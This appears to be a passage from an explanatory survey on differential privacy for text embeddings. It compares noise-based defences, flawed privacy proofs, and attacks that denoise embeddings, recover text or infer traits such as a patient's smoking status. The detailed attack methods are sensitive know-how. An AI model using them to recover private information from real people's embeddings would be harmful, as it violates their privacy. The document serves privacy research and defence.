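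In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on five document collections and found the same trend, with the best balance again at σ = 0.01. They warn that the noise scale needs precise tuning, since slightly too much noise ruins search.

Neither test shows that the noise removed the information, because both used an attack model trained only on clean embeddings. The attacker could run the encoder but had not prepared for the noise. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that training on noisy embeddings might improve the attack. They also caution that a poor reconstruction does not rule out coarser inferences, such as a patient's area of treatment. This matters most for attribute inference, because an attacker who cannot reproduce any sentence of Anna's note may still be able to tell that it describes a smoker.

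Another experiment by Seputis and colleagues suggests that the attack is fragile. They rounded each entry of an embedding to one of about 256 values, a common way to save storage, which changes an entry by at most about 0.4% of the range. Search quality barely changed, but reconstruction scores fell from 59.1 to 19.0 on one collection and from 63.1 to about 20.6 on another. Rounding involves no randomness, and an attacker could easily round their own training data in the same way. Seputis and colleagues expect that this might recover some of the lost detail.

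### Larger noise against an attacker trained on it

Du and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which an attacker tried to infer a hidden trait, a film's genre, from the embedding of a review. The attacker trained a small neural network on about 18,000 noisy embeddings of other reviews, labelled by genre, so it could adjust to the noise.

Without noise, this attack identified 68.7% of genres correctly. With noise, it labelled almost every film "action", the most common genre, and its accuracy fell to 27.6%, even though the attacker knew about the noise. The embeddings remained useful for their intended purpose of telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, with accuracy falling only from 91.8% to 90.6%.

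However, the noise left the reviewer's opinion almost fully exposed. This was intended, but it would also expose any trait closely linked to that opinion. The network was trained with the noise in place, so it probably learned to make opinion stand out above the noise, while its task did not require the same for genre. If a clinic trained an encoder this way to detect lung disease, smoking would probably stand out too, because it helps to predict lung disease.

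The stated guarantee of ε ≈ 8 is a central one, which assumes that someone shuffles all the users' noisy embeddings together so that nobody can tell whose is whose. Protection is weaker against an attacker who knows which embedding belongs to a given user. Reaching 90.6% accuracy on a balanced two-way task with Gaussian noise requires a σ of at most 0.76, which corresponds to a local (unshuffled) ε of at least 14.

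One failed attack does not prove that the genre could not be recovered. An attacker that gives the same answer for almost every review has learned nothing from its training, either because the noise left nothing to learn or because a small network could not find a faint pattern among hundreds of noisy entries. Du and colleagues tried only one kind of attacker for genre.

Du and colleagues' largest reported reductions in risk came with a much larger loss of accuracy. When they added noise to the network's first layer, two attacks that had recovered every word of the original reviews recovered only 12% to 18%. But accuracy in judging opinion was then 63% on short reviews and 50% on long ones, the latter no better than chance. Noise in the final layer kept the embeddings useful, but they do not report results for the word-recovery attacks on that layer.

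### Averaging several people's embeddings

Averaging embeddings allows much less noise for the same privacy guarantee, if recipients do not need a separate embedding for each person. *NeuroMixGDP* (Li, Cao and Yao, 2022) takes this approach for images. It scales down any embedding whose length exceeds a limit, averages randomly chosen groups of about m embeddings, and adds Gaussian noise to each average.

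If the length limit is 1, adding or removing one person's embedding moves the average by at most 1/m, and replacing it moves the average by at most 2/m. With groups of 50, the clinic could therefore cut σ from 9.7 to about 0.19 for one average at ε just under 1. This reduction depends on weighting everyone in the group equally. An existing technique mixes records with random weights, which can give one person nearly all the weight. The sensitivity then stays at 1 however large the group is, so averaging does not reduce the noise needed.

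The clinic would want to release many averages, and Anna's embedding might contribute to several of them, so her total ε would grow. Larger groups reduce the noise further but also blur the differences that recipients want to study. For simple linear models, Li and colleagues show that the best group size is proportional to n/√T, where n is the number of people and T is the number of averages released.

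Large groups also make labels less informative. Suppose the clinic labels each average with the share of its group that has each of ten diagnoses. In random groups of 1,000, these shares would all be close to those among all patients, so no average would represent any particular diagnosis, and the noise would hide the small differences that remained. Li and colleagues call this label collapse. To avoid it, they pick a few diagnoses at random for each group and include only patients who have them.

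On two image collections with many categories, they report that classifiers trained on these averages were more accurate than classifiers trained directly with DP, especially at small ε. They tested the method against membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training images, but not against attribute inference. As with other DP releases, an attacker could still use the averages to learn how smokers' embeddings tend to differ from other people's.

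### Learning where to put the noise

Ordinary noise treats every entry of an embedding alike, although some entries matter more to the intended task and others reveal more about the hidden trait. Shredder, which Fatemehsadat Mireshghallah and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns noise that does little harm to the task. A phone runs the first layers of a network, adds the noise, and sends the result to a server that runs the rest. Training changes only the noise, not the network's weights, and favours noise that is as large as possible while the server still gets the right answer. Repeating this from different starting points produces a collection of noise patterns, and the phone picks one at random each time.

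Learned noise can be much larger than ordinary noise for the same loss of accuracy, but Shredder offers no DP guarantee. Its evaluation measured how much information about the input the noise removed on average, which does not limit what an attacker could learn about one person or one trait. The randomly chosen noise pattern also has to be hard to guess. If the collection of patterns is small and an attacker obtains a copy, they can subtract each pattern in turn and check which result looks like a genuine embedding.

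SPARSE, the method in *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026), concentrates noise on the embedding entries that reveal a chosen subject. The user lists sensitive words, such as names of diseases. SPARSE collects sentences that contain these words and copies each one without them. It then trains a classifier to tell the originals from the copies using as few embedding entries as possible, and adds the most noise to the entries that the classifier relies on.

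Tsai and colleagues retrained their attackers on each defence's noisy embeddings, a stronger test than the one in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. The table shows how often Vec2Text recovered sensitive words from a collection of everyday sentences. It also shows how well the embeddings predicted people's ratings of how similar two sentences were, where 100 is perfect. "Plain" noise is the generalised Laplace mechanism.

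| ε per unit of distance | Words recovered, plain noise | Words recovered, SPARSE | Usefulness, plain noise | Usefulness, SPARSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 60.1% | 60.1% | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| 40 | 48.5% | 47.5% | 74.0 | 74.2 |
| 20 | 38.2% | 37.0% | 72.5 | 73.3 |
| 10 | 22.3% | 19.3% | 60.7 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 7.4% | 4.3% | 29.3 | 34.1 |

Targeting the noise helped modestly on both measures. On another collection of sentences, however, Tsai and colleagues found that SPARSE leaked more than plain noise at ε = 20 and above. At ε = 30, for example, leakage was 14.7% with SPARSE and 11.2% with plain noise.

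The gains looked larger on hospital notes. At ε = 10, recovery of words for the patient's sex fell from 88.4% to 28.5% with SPARSE and to 43.4% with plain noise. Recovery of disease names fell from 70.4% to 18.3% with SPARSE and to 23.3% with plain noise. Tsai and colleagues did not measure how useful the noisy notes remained.

These percentages also understate the risk of attribute inference, because they count only how often the attacker's reconstructed text contains the exact sensitive word. An attacker who only wants to know a patient's sex does not need to reconstruct the note, and could guess correctly about half the time. Recovering the word 28.5% of the time therefore does not mean that the attacker can identify the sex of only 28.5% of patients.

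A simpler attack was harder to stop. Besides Vec2Text, Tsai and colleagues tested a small neural network that predicts which words were present but not their order. On the everyday sentences at ε = 5, SPARSE cut Vec2Text's recovery rate to 4.3%, but the small network's rate fell only to 17.6%, from 53.2% without noise. An attacker who wants to infer a trait would be more likely to use this kind of network than to rebuild whole sentences.

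A word list can also omit words that reveal the same attribute. If the clinic listed "smoker" and "cigarettes", SPARSE would concentrate its noise on the entries that respond to those words, but a mention of Anna's nicotine patches might affect other entries. Tsai and colleagues found that related words received some protection, but less than the listed ones. When they protected a word for gender, its recovery fell by 61%, while recovery of similar words fell by 40.5%.

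An alternative is to delete the sensitive words before computing the embedding. Tsai and colleagues tried this on the everyday sentences, and usefulness fell to 59.5. They conclude that SPARSE offers the better trade-off, but they compared the two at ε = 20, where the attacker still recovered 37% of the sensitive words. Cutting recovery to 4.3% with SPARSE reduced usefulness to 34.1. On these figures, deletion looks better for a user who wants to hide the words themselves, although the rest of the text may still reveal the trait.

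SPARSE's formal guarantee holds only for a distance that weights some entries of the embedding far more than others. Entries that the classifier ignored receive hardly any noise. Under Euclidean distance, the exponent that limits an attacker's evidence could be up to 1,000 times larger than for plain noise at the same ε.

The ε values are hard to reconcile with the results. By the formula in the paper, noise for a 768-entry embedding has an average length of 768/ε, or about 19 at ε = 40. Tsai and colleagues report almost no loss of search quality at that setting on a collection of financial questions. With the same encoder and collection, Morris and colleagues found that noise of length about 2.8 reduced search quality to zero. Unless the embeddings in the SPARSE experiments were far longer, the noise must have been much smaller than the stated ε implies. The comparison between defences may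 still be fair if all used the same scale, but these values of ε are not reliable as a guarantee.

### Mistaken proofs

Some published DP guarantees for embeddings were mathematically wrong. Maheshwari and colleagues found the same mistake in two earlier systems for making text embeddings private, by Lyu and colleagues (2020) and by Plant and colleagues (2021). Both scaled every entry of the embedding to lie between 0 and 1, then added Laplace noise as if the sensitivity were 1.

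A different text can change every entry of an embedding by up to 1, so the sensitivity of an embedding with D entries can be as large as D. Each entry then leaks up to the stated ε, and the leaks add up. An embedding with 768 entries and a stated ε of 1 therefore has a guarantee of only ε = 768. This makes the bound on the attacker's evidence e^768, a number with more than 300 digits, instead of 2.7.

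The correction is simple but reduces accuracy. Maheshwari and colleagues divide the embedding by the sum of its entries' absolute values, which limits the sensitivity to 2, and add Laplace noise with scale 2/ε to each entry. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8, while the average absolute value of an entry in a 768-entry embedding is 0.0013. To recover some accuracy, they train the encoder with the noise in place and penalise it when a simulated attacker can infer the sensitive trait.

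Ivan Habernal found a different mistake in ADePT, a system that rewrites text by compressing it into an embedding, adding noise, and turning the result back into words. As Maheshwari and colleagues explain, ADePT set its Laplace noise according to the straight-line distance between embeddings, but the Laplace mechanism requires the sum of the absolute differences between their entries. If two embeddings differ equally in all 768 entries, that sum is about 28 times the straight-line distance, so the noise would be about 28 times too small. Habernal later showed that DPText, another method for making text embeddings private, also failed to provide the DP claimed for it, because of how it generated random numbers.

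These errors are easy to miss because the systems run normally and their embeddings look noisy. Experiments may not reveal them either, because a system with a faulty proof can withstand one attack and still be vulnerable to others.

### Stated ε and measured leakage

A correct but very large ε does not prove that a system leaks, because the stated, or nominal, ε is only an upper limit. Researchers can also work from the other direction by running an attack and calculating the smallest ε that could have allowed it to do so well. If an attack flags a share TPR of the people who have a trait and a share FPR of those who do not, then ε must be at least

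ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

The result is called an empirical ε. The true ε lies between the empirical and nominal values, which can be very far apart. Tests reported in 2026 found almost no measurable leakage from some text rewriters whose nominal ε exceeded 1,000. Nominal values can easily get this large because the ε for each word is added up. If a rewriter chooses each word with ε = 10, a 100-word note has a total ε of 1,000, even though a realistic attacker may be unable to combine the evidence from all 100 choices.

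A low empirical ε is weaker evidence of protection than it appears, because it depends on the attack. DeSIA attacked exact census tables, which had no DP guarantee at any ε. It found 14% of true cases while wrongly flagging 0.1% of other people, which gives an empirical ε of 4.9 and might be mistaken for moderate protection.

The empirical ε also depends on the trait being inferred. In the film-review experiment by Du and colleagues, the attack on genre did no better than always guessing the most common genre, so its empirical ε was about zero. The same noisy embeddings revealed whether a review was favourable with 90.6% accuracy, which gives an empirical ε of about 2.3 if the error rate was the same for favourable and unfavourable reviews.

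## Why does knowing the embedding network help an attacker use the noise?

An empirical ε depends on the attack behind it, and an attacker who can run the embedding network can mount a much stronger one. Suppose the clinic releases

y = f(x) + noise,

where x is Anna's note, f is the encoder, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each entry. The attacker sees y and knows f and σ, but does not know x or the random numbers. Without f, y is a list of numbers with no obvious connection to smoking. With f, the attacker can work out what the clinic would probably have released for any note they can imagine, and compare that with what it did release.

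### Training on simulated noise

An attacker who knows the encoder embeds labelled notes, adds the same kind of noise the clinic uses, and trains a classifier on the noisy embeddings. One note can supply many training examples, because the attacker can add fresh noise to its embedding each time.

Training with the noise works better than training on clean embeddings because noise changes which entries best reveal the attribute. Suppose half the patients smoke. Smoking shifts entry 12 of an embedding by only 0.004, but that entry otherwise varies little between patients (standard deviation 0.001). Smoking shifts entry 40 by 0.03, but that entry also varies more for other reasons (standard deviation 0.01). The best classifier for clean embeddings gives entry 12 about 13 times as much weight as entry 40 and is right 99% of the time. Noise at σ = 0.01 obscures the shift in entry 12, and this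 classifier's accuracy drops to 62%. A classifier trained with the noise relies on entry 40 instead and is right 86% of the time.

Jamshidi and colleagues tried both kinds of training against the picture-altering system described earlier. A classifier could tell men from women in 97.3% of unaltered photographs. On altered ones, the weak adversary, trained on ordinary photographs, was right 53.6% of the time, while the strong adversary, trained on altered ones, was right 63.2% of the time. With more noise, accuracy levelled off at about 50% for the weak adversary and 60% for the strong one. Women appear in nearly three-fifths of the photographs in this collection, so training on altered pictures may have taught the strong adversary little more than to guess "woman" when unsure.

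Retraining is even more effective against a defence that contains no randomness. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) examines attackers who study a chip's power use to learn what a neural network is processing. One defence altered the data by a fixed, public rule. An attacker can apply the same rule to their training data, so the study treats the defence as obfuscation and does not claim it is secure. It suggests drawing a fresh, secret alteration each time, as random noise on embeddings already does, so that the attacker has no fixed pattern to learn.

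The attacker also needs notes that resemble the clinic's for the simulation. If the attacker trains the classifier on notes from a children's hospital, it may learn signs of smoking that do not apply to Anna, even if the attacker has copied the noise accurately.

### Calculating how likely each candidate is

An attacker with particular candidates in mind does not need to train anything. If the note was x, the probability density of seeing y is proportional to

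exp(−‖y − f(x)‖²/(2σ²)),

where ‖y − f(x)‖ is the straight-line distance between the released embedding and the candidate's clean one. Nearby candidates are more likely, and σ determines by how much.

Suppose Anna's note is either A, which describes a smoker, or B, which does not. The encoder maps them to f(A) = (0.6, 0.8) and f(B) = (0.8, 0.6), and the clinic releases y = (0.65, 0.80).

| | Squared distance from y | Relative likelihood at σ = 0.1 | Relative likelihood at σ = 0.3 |
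|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.0025 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Note B | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Probability of A, from even odds | | 95% | 58% |

At σ = 0.1, A is about 20 times as likely as B to produce this release. If the attacker started with a 20% probability that Anna smokes, the release raises it to 83%. At σ = 0.3, the same release raises it only to 26%.

The attacker could learn more or less from another release than from this one. Over all possible draws of the noise, choosing the nearer candidate is right 92% of the time at σ = 0.1 and 68% at σ = 0.3. Because the attacker's gain varies between releases, *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012), which models an attacker who revises their beliefs after seeing a release, measures both the average gain and the gain from the most revealing output.

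No other use of y could beat this comparison. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result that comparing likelihoods gives the fewest missed cases for any chosen rate of false alarms. The attacker needs f to make the comparison, because they have to know where f maps A and B before noise is added.

A long list of candidates doesn't stop the attacker if σ is small. For example, if the clinic writes its notes from a template, the attacker could list a million possible notes, including Anna's. If no other note on the list has an embedding within 0.2 of hers, choosing the candidate nearest the noisy embedding will almost never give the wrong note at σ = 0.01. At σ = 0.1, a single other note at that distance would be nearer than Anna's 16% of the time, so with many such notes the nearest would often be wrong.

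The calculation is less reliable for free text, because Anna's exact note may not be on the list. Suppose the two nearest candidates are both wrong, at distances of 0.50 and 0.51 from y. At σ = 0.01, the formula makes the nearer one e⁵⁰ times as likely, although the difference in distance may have nothing to do with smoking. A classifier trained on simulated noise is more reliable, because it learns what smokers' notes have in common.

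Some attackers can reach the encoder only through a service that adds noise to every embedding it returns. They can still submit a candidate text 100 times and average the results, which reduces the noise in its embedding from 0.01 to 0.001. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can do this for their own texts, but not for the hidden text if they have only one noisy embedding of it.

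### Adding up weak evidence

Noise can hide a trait in every entry of an embedding and still fail to hide it in the embedding as a whole. Suppose smoking shifts each of 768 entries by 0.001, and the noise in each entry has σ = 0.01, ten times the shift. A guess based on one entry is barely better than chance. But the noise in different entries is independent, so when the attacker sums the entries, the noise tends to cancel while the shifts add up.

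If δ is the list of shifts and ‖δ‖ is its length, the best guess from even odds is right with probability

Φ(‖δ‖/(2σ)).

With equal shifts, ‖δ‖ grows with the square root of the number of entries. Across all 768 it is 0.028, almost three times σ.

| Entries the attacker uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 768 | 92% |
| 768, in each of four releases with fresh noise | 99.7% |

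In this example, the attacker needs only the average of all 768 entries. The noise in that average has a standard deviation of only 0.00036, while smoking still shifts it by 0.001. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) gives a similar equivalence for an attacker who wants to learn the mean behind n numbers. Releasing all n numbers with noise σ leads the attacker to the same beliefs as releasing their average with noise σ/√n. A designer who compares σ with a typical entry, or with the shift in one entry, will therefore overestimate the protection.

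The shifts can differ in size and sign. The attacker multiplies each entry by the shift they expect in it, so negative shifts don't cancel positive ones and larger shifts count for more. To choose these weights, the attacker has to know the pattern of shifts, and the encoder helps them learn it.

For any test based on independent Gaussian noise, *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) gives the limit

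TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + ‖δ‖/σ),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. At a false positive rate of 0.001, an attacker who knows the shifts could reach a true positive rate of 37% in this example. At the clinic, they would correctly name about 70 of the 188 smokers and wrongly accuse about one non-smoker. Four releases would let them name 187.

Tai (2026), in *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, derives a related result for embeddings of brain-wave recordings. The attacker's estimate of a trait has a correlation of 1/√(1 + σ²/α) with its true value, where α measures how strongly the whole embedding responds to the trait. For the clinic's embeddings, the correlation is 0.05 from one entry and 0.81 from all 768. Tai describes the model as stylised and does not fit it to real embeddings.

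The 92% figure is based on the idealised assumptions that the attacker knows the exact pattern of shifts and that embeddings do not otherwise vary among smokers or among non-smokers.

An attacker who has to learn the pattern from noisy examples will do worse. Accuracy would be about 62% with 10 noisy embeddings from smokers and 10 from non-smokers, 79% with 100 of each, and 90% with 1,000 of each. Being able to run the encoder helps partly because the attacker can embed every labelled note they have, and can do so without noise if the encoder is public.

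Variation between notes is a greater obstacle. Smokers' notes also differ in length, style and diagnosis, and these differences change their embeddings too. If they gave each entry an independent standard deviation of 0.036, about the size of a typical entry, an attacker would be only 65% accurate even without noise. Noise at σ = 0.01 would reduce this by about half a percentage point, which is all an attacker could recover from further releases of the same note. The noise would then protect hardly anyone, because the variation between notes would already provide nearly all the protection. Real variation is less evenly spread, so an attacker can look for combinations of entries in which notes differ little except in whether the patient smokes.

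### Removing noise from an embedding

Sometimes the attacker wants a cleaner copy of the embedding, for example to feed it into a program that expects clean ones. The simplest way is to shrink each entry by the right amount. Suppose the clean entry z varies between notes with mean zero and variance s², and the attacker estimates it by multiplying the noisy entry by a number g. The average squared error is

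(1 − g)²s² + g²σ².

The first term is the error from shrinking the true value, and the second is the noise that remains. Setting the derivative with respect to g to zero gives

g = s²/(s² + σ²),

which engineers call the Wiener gain. At σ = 0.01, an entry with s = 0.05 has a gain of 0.96, so the attacker leaves it almost alone. An entry with s = 0.002 has a gain of 0.04, so the attacker practically discards it.

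The attacker does not need clean data to find a suitable gain, because the variance of the noisy entries is s² + σ². Subtracting the known σ² leaves s². Kim, Park and Jung (2026), in *Enhanced Differentially Private Mechanisms via Empirical Bayes*, use this idea to make private statistics more accurate for honest users. One of their methods, the James–Stein estimator, finds a single gain for a list of p numbers from the length of the noisy list:

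1 − (p − 2)σ²/‖y‖².

For a typical 768-entry embedding of length 1 with noise at σ = 0.01, this comes to 0.93. Multiplying every entry by 0.93 reduces the squared error by only 7% and doesn't help an attacker infer a trait, because the proportions between entries stay the same.

An attacker can remove much more of the noise if clean embeddings vary in only some directions. The noise pushes an embedding in all 768 directions, including many in which the encoder's output hardly varies. An attacker who knows the encoder's usual outputs can recognise movement in those directions as noise and remove it. *UNSURE* (Tachella, Davies and Jacques, 2024) reports that if clean signals occupy only k of n dimensions, the best denoiser leaves an average squared error of about σ²k/n in each entry, instead of σ².

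Wang and colleagues estimated that clean text embeddings vary in about 48 directions locally. If those directions were the same everywhere, an ideal denoiser could remove 94% of the squared error and cut the length of the noise from 0.28 to 0.07. Their denoiser removed 29% of the squared error with one encoder and 24% with another. Real embeddings probably lie near a curved surface, which is harder to learn than a fixed set of directions. Consistent with this, noise raised their estimate of the number of local directions from 47.65 to 51.15, and denoising brought it back to between 47.19 and 47.65.

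A general formula shows which way a denoiser should move an embedding. If p(y) is the probability density of noisy embeddings, the best estimate of the clean one, on average, is

y + σ²∇log p(y).

The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which log p(y) rises fastest. The denoiser therefore moves y towards regions where noisy embeddings are more common, and moves it further when the noise is larger.

An attacker with a public encoder can embed many texts, add noise, and train a neural network to recover each clean embedding from its noisy version. Tachella and Davies (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data*, explain that with enough data and a flexible enough network, the output approximates the average of all the clean signals that could have produced the noisy input y, weighted by how probable each is given y.

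### Training a denoiser without clean examples

If the service adds noise to every output, the attacker may have no clean embeddings to train on. A formula that Charles Stein published in 1981, called Stein's unbiased risk estimate, lets them train a denoiser anyway. For a denoiser h and an embedding with d entries, the estimate is

‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ².

The formula's average over the noise equals the average true squared error, ‖h(y) − z‖², even though the formula doesn't contain the clean embedding z. The divergence, div h(y), is the sum of the rates at which each entry of the denoiser's output changes with the corresponding entry of its input.

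The attacker needs the formula because expanding the true error produces a term in which the noise multiplies the denoiser's output, which they cannot calculate without knowing the noise. Stein proved that for Gaussian noise, the average of that term depends only on σ² and the divergence. An output that follows every small change in its input will also follow the noise, so a high divergence means that the denoiser is letting noise through.

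The estimate gives sensible results for two simple denoisers. The first returns y unchanged, so the first term of the estimate is zero and the divergence is d. The estimate is then 2dσ² − dσ² = dσ², which is the average squared length of the noise. The second denoiser multiplies every entry by g. The average estimate is smallest when g = 1 − σ²/(s² + σ²), which is the Wiener gain again, found this time without any clean data.

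Researchers have used the same method to train neural networks on noisy images, as in *Training Deep Learning Based Denoisers without Ground Truth Data* (2018). These networks can perform about as well as those trained on clean images. When *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?* (2025) replaced clean training images with Stein's estimate, its results were similar. Wang and colleagues applied the method to text embeddings, training on up to seven million texts. They estimated the divergence by making five small random changes to each embedding and measuring the effect on the output, which is much faster than testing all 768 entries separately.

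Denoising is post-processing, so it cannot add information about Anna. An attacker with the best possible classifier for noisy embeddings would gain nothing from denoising. Real attackers can benefit because they have limited training data, or because they want to use a program built for clean embeddings. The benefit may be small for a simple trait, since a classifier trained on noisy embeddings already learns to give unreliable entries less weight. When Tai applied the Wiener gain before training such a classifier, its accuracy in telling sleep from waking rose by at most 1.8 percentage points.

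### Estimating the noise scale

Keeping σ secret gives little protection if the attacker can query the service. They can submit the same text n times and measure how much the answers differ. The clean embedding is the same every time, so all the variation comes from the noise. Wang and colleagues estimate the variance as

σ̂² = Σ‖yⱼ − ȳ‖²/(d(n − 1)),

where ȳ is the average of the n answers. Each query supplies 768 measurements of the noise, so a few are enough. Ten queries give a typical error of about 1.7% for σ², which is about 0.85% for σ. Even two queries would give σ to within about 2.6%.

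If the service stores its noise and reuses it for the same text, an attacker learns nothing by repeating a query. But an attacker who can run the clean encoder can subtract f(x) from the noisy answer for a single text to recover all 768 random numbers, and from them estimate σ to within about 2.6%.

An attacker who has only a collection of noisy embeddings can still estimate σ. The method in *UNSURE* relies on clean signals filling only a small part of the space. If they occupied 48 of 768 dimensions, it would overestimate σ by about 3%. If clean embeddings vary equally in every direction, the method fails because, as Tachella and colleagues show, it cannot distinguish their variation from the noise. There are also methods for when the type of noise is unknown, such as the image denoiser in *Learning to Recorrupt* (2026).

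How much an error in σ matters depends on how the attacker uses σ. In the choice between notes A and B, an attacker who believed that σ was 0.12 when it was 0.10 would still choose A, but with 89% confidence instead of 95%. A denoiser trained with Stein's estimate is more sensitive, because a wrong σ trains it to remove the wrong amount of noise. Tachella and colleagues describe such denoisers as brittle when σ is wrong.

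### Why this does not break differential privacy

None of these methods can exceed a correct DP bound, which accounts for an attacker who knows f and σ and compares likelihoods perfectly. The bound also accounts for evidence that adds up across the embedding's entries, because the sensitivity is how far the whole embedding can move.

For Gaussian noise, dividing this distance by σ gives a number, μ, that limits every attack. With a sensitivity of 2 and σ = 9.7, μ is 0.21, which limits accuracy to 54%. As Kim and colleagues set out, the combined μ for several releases is the square root of the sum of their squared μ values. Four releases with fresh noise therefore double μ and raise the limit to 58%. The trait that an attacker could infer with 92% accuracy at σ = 0.01 moves the embedding by much less than 2, so one release at σ = 9.7 would leave the attacker's accuracy at about 50.1%.

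The attacks succeed when the noise is too small compared with how far the trait moves the embedding, as it is at σ = 0.01, or when it is badly distributed across the entries. Suppose smoking shifts two entries by 0.02 each, and the designer adds noise with σ = 0.3 to one and σ = 0.01 to the other. The attacker ignores the noisier entry and is right 84% of the time. Dividing the same total variance equally between the two entries would reduce that to 53%. SPARSE runs this risk because it concentrates noise on some entries, and an attacker who can run the encoder can look for entries that it missed.

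## What have attacks on noisy embeddings recovered?

Attackers who account for the noise have recovered most of the words in short texts from embeddings protected with noise at σ = 0.01, the setting that looked best in earlier tests. Fewer experiments have measured whether attackers can infer traits. Those experiments suggest that traits survive noise better than exact wording does, and that an attacker may be able to infer them while knowing little about the noise.

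### Rebuilding text through a noisy encoder

Wang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can send any text to the encoder but receives only a noisy embedding, and who knows or estimates σ. Their attack, DAEI (denoising-aware embedding inversion), first passes the target's embedding through a denoiser trained without clean examples. It then gives the result to Vec2Text, which guesses a text and repeatedly corrects the guess.

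Tests of the attack used noise at σ = 0.01, two encoders (GTR-base and GTE-base), and texts cut to 32 word-pieces. The table gives BLEU from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100. Word overlap is the F1 score, which combines the share of guessed words that are correct with the share of original words found, in any order.

| Attack | GTR, BLEU | GTR, word overlap | GTE, BLEU | GTE, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
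| Trained on clean embeddings | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Trained on noisy embeddings | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| With a denoiser | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| With a denoiser and text generator trained together (DAEI) | 0.49 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| No noise to remove | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.44 | 0.76 |

BLEU makes the noise look more protective than word overlap does, because it rewards runs of consecutive words. With GTR, even the attack that ignored the noise had a word overlap of 0.50. Some of that overlap comes from words such as "the", which reveal nothing. But an attacker who recovers "cough", "nicotine" and "patches" from Anna's note in the wrong order can infer that she probably smokes, even though the recovered text has a low BLEU score.

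Adding a denoiser raised the attack's BLEU score from 0.19 to 0.49. Denoising cannot add information to an embedding, so the attack without a denoiser had left much of the available information unused. A designer who tested only that attack would have concluded that the noise worked even against a model trained on noisy embeddings.

Training the denoiser together with the text generator made the denoiser slightly worse at recovering the clean embedding, but raised the generated text's BLEU score from 0.36 to 0.49. Joint training leads the denoiser to keep features that help predict words, even if it recovers the embedding as a whole less accurately. An attacker who wanted to know whether Anna smokes could similarly train a denoiser to keep evidence of smoking.

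The attack also worked when the noise level differed from the one used in training. Wang and colleagues trained it on GTR embeddings at σ = 0.01, and it reached a BLEU of 0.49 when tested at σ = 0.005, 0.46 at σ = 0.015 and 0.40 at σ = 0.02. A service that secretly varied σ between 0.005 and 0.015 from one embedding to the next would therefore gain little protection. This is consistent with the finding that denoisers trained with Stein's estimate are sensitive to a wrong σ, because here the attacker used the correct σ for training and only the target's noise differed.

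On unfamiliar subjects, DAEI recovered medical exam questions better than news articles. For the exam questions, it reached a BLEU of 0.49, compared with 0.17 for the attack trained on noisy embeddings and 0.67 without noise. For the news articles, it reached only 0.08, but the score was just 0.10 even without noise. The articles averaged about 61 word-pieces, compared with 22 to 30 in the other collections, which Wang and colleagues suggest made them harder to recover.

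This kind of attack works much less well on longer texts. When Seputis and colleagues ran Vec2Text on embeddings without noise, BLEU fell from 0.95 for questions of about 16 word-pieces to 0.08 for news articles of 128. A full hospital note would probably also be hard to reconstruct word for word, even without noise, though its embedding might still reveal a trait.

### Why comparing two noisy embeddings misleads an attack

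Vec2Text relies on the difference between the target's embedding and that of its current guess. If the encoder adds noise to everything it returns, both embeddings are noisy. Writing z for the clean embedding of Anna's note and f(x̂) for that of the guess, the attacker sees

(z + ε₁) − (f(x̂) + ε₂) = [z − f(x̂)] + (ε₁ − ε₂).

The term in brackets is useful to the attacker, and the rest is noise. Because ε₁ and ε₂ are independent, their variances add even though the attacker subtracts one from the other, so the noise in each entry of the difference has variance 2σ². Across 768 entries at σ = 0.01, this noise has a typical length of 0.39, compared with 0.28 for the noise in one embedding. Wang and colleagues call this the "Double Noise Trap".

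If the attacker guesses Anna's note exactly, the true difference between the embeddings is zero, but noise gives the observed difference a length of about 0.39. If a wrong guess has a clean embedding 0.2 away from Anna's, the observed length is about 0.44. The attacker can barely tell these cases apart by length. The direction is also a poor guide, because the true difference accounts for only about a fifth of the observed squared length in the second case. As guesses improve, the true difference shrinks while the noise stays the same size, so the attack starts changing its guess to fit the noise.

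This problem may not fully explain why earlier attacks failed. DAEI denoises both embeddings before comparing them, but its denoiser removed only about 29% of the squared error in GTR embeddings. If the remaining errors were independent, the difference between the two embeddings would still contain noise of length 0.33, more than a single embedding contains before denoising. Some of DAEI's advantage probably comes from giving the text generator a cleaner starting point.

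An attacker can also avoid most of the doubling without a denoiser. Averaging ten answers for each guess reduces the noise in the comparison from 0.39 to 0.29, unless the service reuses its noise. An attacker with a clean copy of the encoder can remove ε₂. A determined attacker could therefore probably recover more than DAEI did.

### Searching with a clean copy of the encoder

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, assume that the attacker has the clean encoder, which is realistic when its weights are public. Their attack, ZSInvert, does not need a model trained for each encoder. It uses a language model to build sentences one word-piece at a time. At each step, it considers 30 ways to continue each of 30 partial sentences, embeds all 900 candidates and keeps the 30 whose embeddings are most similar to the target embedding.

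The attack then prompts the language model for sentences similar to its best result and searches again. Finally, a correction model, trained on reconstructions of just 400 documents, turns the candidates into a single guess. Nine rounds took about 90 seconds per text on one graphics processor.

The table shows word overlap for passages from a collection of web pages. The attack made no allowance for the noise.

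| Encoder | No noise | σ = 0.001 | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
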